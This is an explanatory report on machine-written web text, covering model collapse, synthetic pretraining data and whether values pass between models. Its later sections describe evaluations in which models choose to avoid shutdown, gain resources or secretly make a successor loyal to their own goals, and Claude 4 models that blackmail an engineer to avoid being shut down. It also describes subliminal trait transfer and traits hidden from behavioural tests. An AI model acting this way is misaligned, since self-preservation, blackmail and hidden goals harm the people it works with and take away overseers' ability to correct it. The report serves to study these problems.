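Any amount of human text eventually solves this problem. If one sample in ten comes from people, the error in this example levels off, then starts falling again after about ten million samples as the model comes across the missing items. The team also tested a model that finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. When trained on an earlier model's output, it failed to learn some answers that a model trained on the original data had learned.

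*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of mistakes in generated training data. In its mathematical setting, generated data give systematically different answers from real data, and the two aren't labelled. If $p$ is the generated share of a very large dataset, the model's extra error is proportional to $p^2$. Adding more data can't remove this error unless $p$ shrinks towards zero.

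The paper's abstract says that even 1% of generated data can lead to collapse, meaning that larger datasets stop helping. *Context Collapse* (2026), which discusses this research, puts the figure at 0.1%. But the formula has no threshold at either value. A 1% share causes only 0.01% of the extra error that training entirely on generated data would cause. A 24% share, the estimated machine-written portion of recent web pages with a reasonable amount of text, would cause about 6%.

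Machine-written text contains both omissions and mistakes. If a chatbot leaves out an unusual error message, one good human explanation may be enough to fill the gap. But one may not be enough if hundreds of pages repeat a chatbot's wrong explanation, because a future model would also learn from those pages.

### Tests on real web crawls

Hugging Face looked for signs of harm by training 192 small models, two on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots up to spring 2024. Phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in the snapshots after early 2023. Models trained on the last few snapshots still did well on general tests, so the machine-written text doesn't seem to have done drastic harm.

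This is a before-and-after comparison, and newer snapshots differ from older ones in many other ways. Hugging Face could not explain why some earlier snapshots had also produced much better models than others. Machine-written text was also still fairly rare in spring 2024. Based on growth rates estimated since, it made up about 8% of pages with a reasonable amount of text, a third of its share in August 2026. Hugging Face says it is unclear whether the result holds for much larger training runs.

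The tests also measured broad abilities, so they could have missed the loss of facts that few people ask about. Because these models were trained on only 27 billion tokens of text, they may never have learned many such facts.

### Why rewritten text can help

Developers also add machine-written text to training data on purpose. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small language models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or math problems. They then trained new models on an equal mix of rewritten and original text and gave them 12 tests.

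Models trained on DCLM, a well-regarded web corpus, scored 13.8 on average, while those trained on the mixture with mathematics problems scored 15.3. All four kinds of rewritten text beat DCLM when mixed with original text. When the team varied the proportions, the best results came from corpora that were 60% to 80% rewritten.

Models still benefited from original text. With tutorials, the average score was 14.3 for the mixture of original and rewritten text and 12.3 for rewritten text alone. On two tests of everyday common sense, models trained on the mixtures did worse than those trained on DCLM. The team suggests that rewriting removes some of the variety of ordinary language.

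Variety was also important in the rewritten text. Models trained on text rewritten by SmolLM2 did better than those trained on text rewritten by Qwen 3. Qwen 3 followed the format perfectly in a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, but 115 of them began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions in only 68% of its sample, but its most common opening appeared just three times.

So text isn't harmful just because a machine wrote it, but these experiments don't show that the machine-written pages on the web are harmless. The team chose the source pages, gave a model each one to rewrite, and controlled how much of the result to use. But someone who asks a chatbot for a page about a product may give it hardly any information, so it has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training.

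Rewriting also can't supply missing knowledge. It can turn one good explanation of an error into a tutorial, a table and a quiz, which may help a model learn it. But if nobody has published an explanation, there is nothing to rewrite.

### Coding ability rose while the forums emptied

So far, any loss of forum posts has not stopped models from getting much better at programming. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. New questions on Stack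 Overflow almost stopped over much the same period.

This is strong evidence that developers don't need a steady supply of new forum posts to improve models' general programming ability. But models might have improved even faster with the missing posts. Developers used more computing power and better training methods in the same period, which could have hidden a loss. Nobody can observe how the same models would have done with those posts.

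An average can also hide a large loss of rare knowledge. If 2% of programming tasks depended on obscure facts, and models' success on those tasks fell from 60% to 30%, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, too little to notice next to the gains METR reports. Tests with checkable answers may also favour the abilities that developers improve by training models on checkable tasks.

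Better general ability can make up for some missing knowledge. A coding agent can read a new library's documentation and source code and test several solutions, so it may not need a forum post that explains an error. Ability helps less when the answer isn't in the code or its output. An agent can test whether a database works today, but it can't learn from the code that three companies abandoned the database after two years because it was too expensive to maintain. Someone from one of those companies would have to write that down where the agent, or the developers of a later model, could find it.

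## Will future models inherit the values of earlier ones?

Future models could inherit some values from earlier ones, because text that one model writes can change how another model trained on it behaves. Researchers have shown this with documents designed to change a model's behavior. Nobody has yet shown that the machine-written text already on the web has the same effect.

In this section, "values" means measurable tendencies in what a model endorses or does, such as how often it agrees with a user's false claim or chooses to deceive someone in a test. A model can have these tendencies whether or not it has convictions.

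Values can pass from one model to the next through the web only if chatbots change the values expressed in public text and that text survives developers' filters. A new model must then learn those values in pretraining and keep them through post-training. Researchers have tested these last two steps in some detail, but they have measured very little about the web text itself.

### Has public text changed its values?

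Machine-written pages are more cheerful than other pages, but a page's cheerfulness doesn't show which values it promotes. The writing experiments come closer to measuring values. In them, AI help made people's political opinions seem more extreme and moved Indian writers towards American habits. However, the participants wrote those texts for researchers, so the results don't show what has happened to the web.

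No published study seems to have compared the values expressed in web text or training corpora from before and after 2022. In a related study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rewrite texts, then measured how the link between people's wording and five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) changed. This shows what rewriting does to a given text, but not how much rewritten text people publish or which values that text expresses.

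Even a clear difference between machine-written and human text might change a whole corpus only slightly. Suppose 30% of human-written pages on a moral question favour one answer, compared with 40% of machine-written pages. If models wrote a quarter of the pages, the overall share would rise from 30% to 32.5%. The shift would be larger on a new subject that people had written little about.

### Filters can remove values or add them

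Filtering could strengthen or weaken such a shift. Nobody has published an estimate of whether the filters behind a major corpus favour pages that express particular values, but developers can remove a subject when they want to. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, which took out 9.3% of their pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a project called SafeLM that also rewrote unsafe documents as safer stories and added material for moral education.

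A model that selects training data can pass on a tendency without writing any of the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested a method in which a model is given a biasing instruction and then scores pairs of answers in an existing dataset. The researchers kept the pairs that best matched the bias. Models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic, meaning they changed their factual answers to suit the user's beliefs. The effect appeared even in models different from the one that did the scoring.

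The researchers selected those pairs to produce a bias, which ordinary quality filters are not designed to do, and the data were for post-training. Still, FineWeb-Edu's filter was trained on a language model's ratings, so a later model could in principle pick up some of the rating model's preferences from text that people wrote.

### What a model learns from reading about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether pretraining text affects values. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The main difference between the models was the text about AI in their training data.

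One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on the same data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of text. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved well when a lot was at stake, while the other's described AI systems that behaved badly.

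To measure the effect, the team used 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always had a practical benefit, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The team asked each question in eight ways, with the two answers in both orders, and counted how often the model chose the misaligned action.

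Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions in the "article" group, the team produced about 2,800 documents about similar situations in each direction. It produced none for the 1,503 textbook questions, which let it test whether the effect extended to situations without matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
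|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model that read about well-behaved AI did equally well on the textbook questions, so it had not just memorised answers. But both groups of questions cover similar dangers, such as deception and seeking power. The result shows that the model applied what it had read to new situations of a familiar kind, but not that its values changed more generally.

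The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker. A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The ordinary model may have had no consistent tendency for the bad examples to change. Or it may have chosen well on some questions and badly on others, which an average would hide. The team could afford only one training run for each kind of data, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary by chance.

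### What remained after post-training

The team then gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of answers to make them more likely to give the better one. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI.

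After post-training, the benefit of the good examples remained and the harm from the bad examples was gone. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. The team suggests that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has already learned what it looks like.

The timing of the documents also mattered. In further runs, the team added them only near the end of base training. Adding good examples in the last 1% gave a misaligned rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the team spread ten times as many throughout base training. Adding bad examples late could also increase misalignment in a way that post-training did not remove. Since developers use ordinary web text mostly in early pretraining, a change in the values it expresses may affect the finished model less than its share of the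 training tokens suggests.

This test made it fairly easy for inherited values to persist. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the questions were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The team also left out reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers or actions), which leading developers use a lot.

More extensive post-training might erase more of what a model inherits. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' behaviour with people's in psychological experiments. Before post-training, newer models resembled people more closely than older ones did, but post-training also moved them further away. This shows that post-training can override much of what a model learned from human text, although resembling people isn't the same as sharing their values.

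### Why the web is a weaker influence

The synthetic documents were far more concentrated than any likely change in the web. They made up only 1% of all tokens but about a tenth of the text about AI, even by the blocklist's broad definition. They all favored the same choice and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

Ordinary text about AI had much less effect per token than designed text. Removing about 46 billion tokens of ordinary text about AI from pretraining lowered the misaligned rate on article questions by 14 percentage points. Adding about 5 billion tokens of designed text lowered it by 36 points, roughly 24 times as much per token. This comparison is crude, because removing and adding text may work differently, but it is a reason not to assume that 1% of ordinary web pages could do the same.

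Most machine-written pages also contain nothing about how an AI should behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a theory that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, a story about an AI that refuses to lie should affect the assistant's honesty more than a page about garden furniture. Work on more specific values has used one-sided material too. For instance, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tested whether models could learn compassion for animals from a few thousand examples that all favoured it.

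If chatbots gradually changed the web, the change would come from many different models, whose tendencies might partly cancel out, and from the people who edited their text. Software, subjects and filters would change over the same years, so comparing an older model with a newer one would not show how much of the difference came from machine-written pages.

Tice and colleagues also chose which values the documents would express. The models that wrote the documents described good or bad behaviour on request, whatever their own tendencies. The experiment therefore shows that machine-written text can carry values into a later model, but not that a model passes on its own values whenever it writes.

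### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A model can sometimes pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random numbers. The researcher then discards any output that contains more than numbers and trains a "student" model on the rest. The student may then choose cats much more often than before when asked about its favourite animal.

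In Cloud's experiments, this worked only if the teacher and student came from the same starting model or from two that behaved very similarly. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in the starting model's parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how changes in the parameters alter the model's output on number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ towards that output, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

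$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers never moves the student against the teacher's overall change, which includes whatever made the teacher love cats. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts with different parameters, because its $J$ is different.

### Does the starting model have to be the same?

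The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting model, but later work has found weaker transfer when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) trained thousands of students from two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any control student was. The control students had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

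| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starts and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starts and corpora | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The transfer between different models is real, since chance would rarely produce so many students above every control, but it is small and unreliable. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

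*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a shared starting point is necessary for transfer. Tang's results contradict that as a strict rule. An effect of one or two points would be easy to miss in an experiment with fewer students.

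The effect can be fragile even when the models match. Nief and colleagues used numbers to teach a Qwen model to prefer wolves, which raised its rate of mentioning them from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect also vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters rather than a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. But Tang and colleagues got transfer without an adapter in a small Pythia model, so the adapter isn't always essential.

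It is also unclear how much we can learn about values from these experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher model prefers owls, a student model that starts naming owls may have acquired that preference, or the concept of owls may just be easier to trigger. Similarly, a model that mentions honesty more often has not necessarily become more honest.

### From number lists to ordinary prose

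Ordinary prose may carry traits between different models better than numbers do, because any model can learn from its meaning. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which positive or negative feeling towards a person or thing passed between different models through generated text. It also cites one in which a preference for an animal passed through faithful paraphrases, even when the original text opposed that preference. If this happens widely, people who ask a chatbot to polish their writing could pass some of its tendencies to future models without changing their own argument.

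*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports, by contrast, that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal. The two findings may be compatible, because paraphrasing a teacher model's output could remove the patterns that carry its trait, while a teacher model that does the paraphrasing could add those patterns to the text it paraphrases.

Subliminal learning seems more likely within one company than across the web, because a developer often trains one version of a model on the output of another version with the same starting point. A new model pretrained from scratch has a different starting point, and it trains on text from many models mixed with human writing. Tang and colleagues found that number lists passed on little to student models taken from early in pretraining, when models train on most of their ordinary web text. But they trained these unfinished models only briefly,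 and on number lists, so the result may not hold for pretraining on prose.

### Ten generations of owls

A trait can persist through several generations of models under favourable conditions. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls. They used number lists generated by each copy to train a fresh copy of the original model, then used that model's lists to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

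The first three models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. After one generation of training on numbers, the average rate was 55.6%. From then on it fell by an average of about 10% of its previous value per generation, reaching 21.1% by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The team chose two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical chain might lose the trait faster. Every student also started from the same model and learned only from its predecessor's output. In a real corpus, human writing and text from unrelated models would dilute the signal.

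Vo and colleagues also found that a test of behaviour can miss an inherited trait. When they removed the standard instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with a preference for owls. When the team added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model, it began to mention owls even without the instructions. A developer could therefore conclude that post-training had erased a value when it had only hidden the value in the situations tested.

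### Stories that changed Claude's behaviour

Some of the best evidence that values can carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company plans to shut down an AI, and the AI discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails the engineer.

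The team thinks Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so on a different kind of task they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, perhaps from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

To change those expectations, the team had language models write documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It also had them write stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

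Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples of good behaviour alone can have a narrow effect. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in those examples explained their ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases this close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better in the audits.

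The effect depended heavily on the quality of the machine-written text. Before using the advice conversations, the team had Claude rewrite its answers to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misaligned rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Few people revise a chatbot's answers this carefully before posting them online, so their text would probably have a much weaker effect.

A December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the weaker results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where success depended on the kind of training. The two sources suggest that values can carry over to new situations,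 but that developers can't count on it.

If a model generalises poorly, values it picked up from the web might influence it only in situations like those it had read about. But if post-training also works only in narrow contexts, it would leave those values in place in situations that developers had not thought to test.

### Helpfulness, flattery and festivals

Inherited values may be good ones. If chatbots tend to give careful explanations and advise people against dangerous shortcuts, a later model could learn those habits from the pages they wrote. The results from Tice and Kutasov are better evidence for passing on good behaviour than bad. But both teams were trying to improve their models, and nobody selects web pages with the same care.

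Flattery is less likely to spread through ordinary web pages, because chatbots mostly flatter people in private conversations. It could enter a model more directly when developers train on those conversations or on people's ratings of them.

One culture's norms could spread if chatbots lead writers from other cultures to leave out details of their own. For example, if Indian writers accept a chatbot's suggestions when they describe Diwali, later models' training data will contain fewer accounts of the festival's distinctive customs. Those models might then present the generic version of Diwali as the normal one. Nobody has tested this by training models on texts written with and without such suggestions.

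Bland web text could make safety training harder. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did, so a model may need some examples of bad conduct to learn what to avoid. If chatbots made most of the web polite and cautious, later models would train on fewer such examples. But people still write most web pages without a model's help, so bad examples are unlikely to run out soon.
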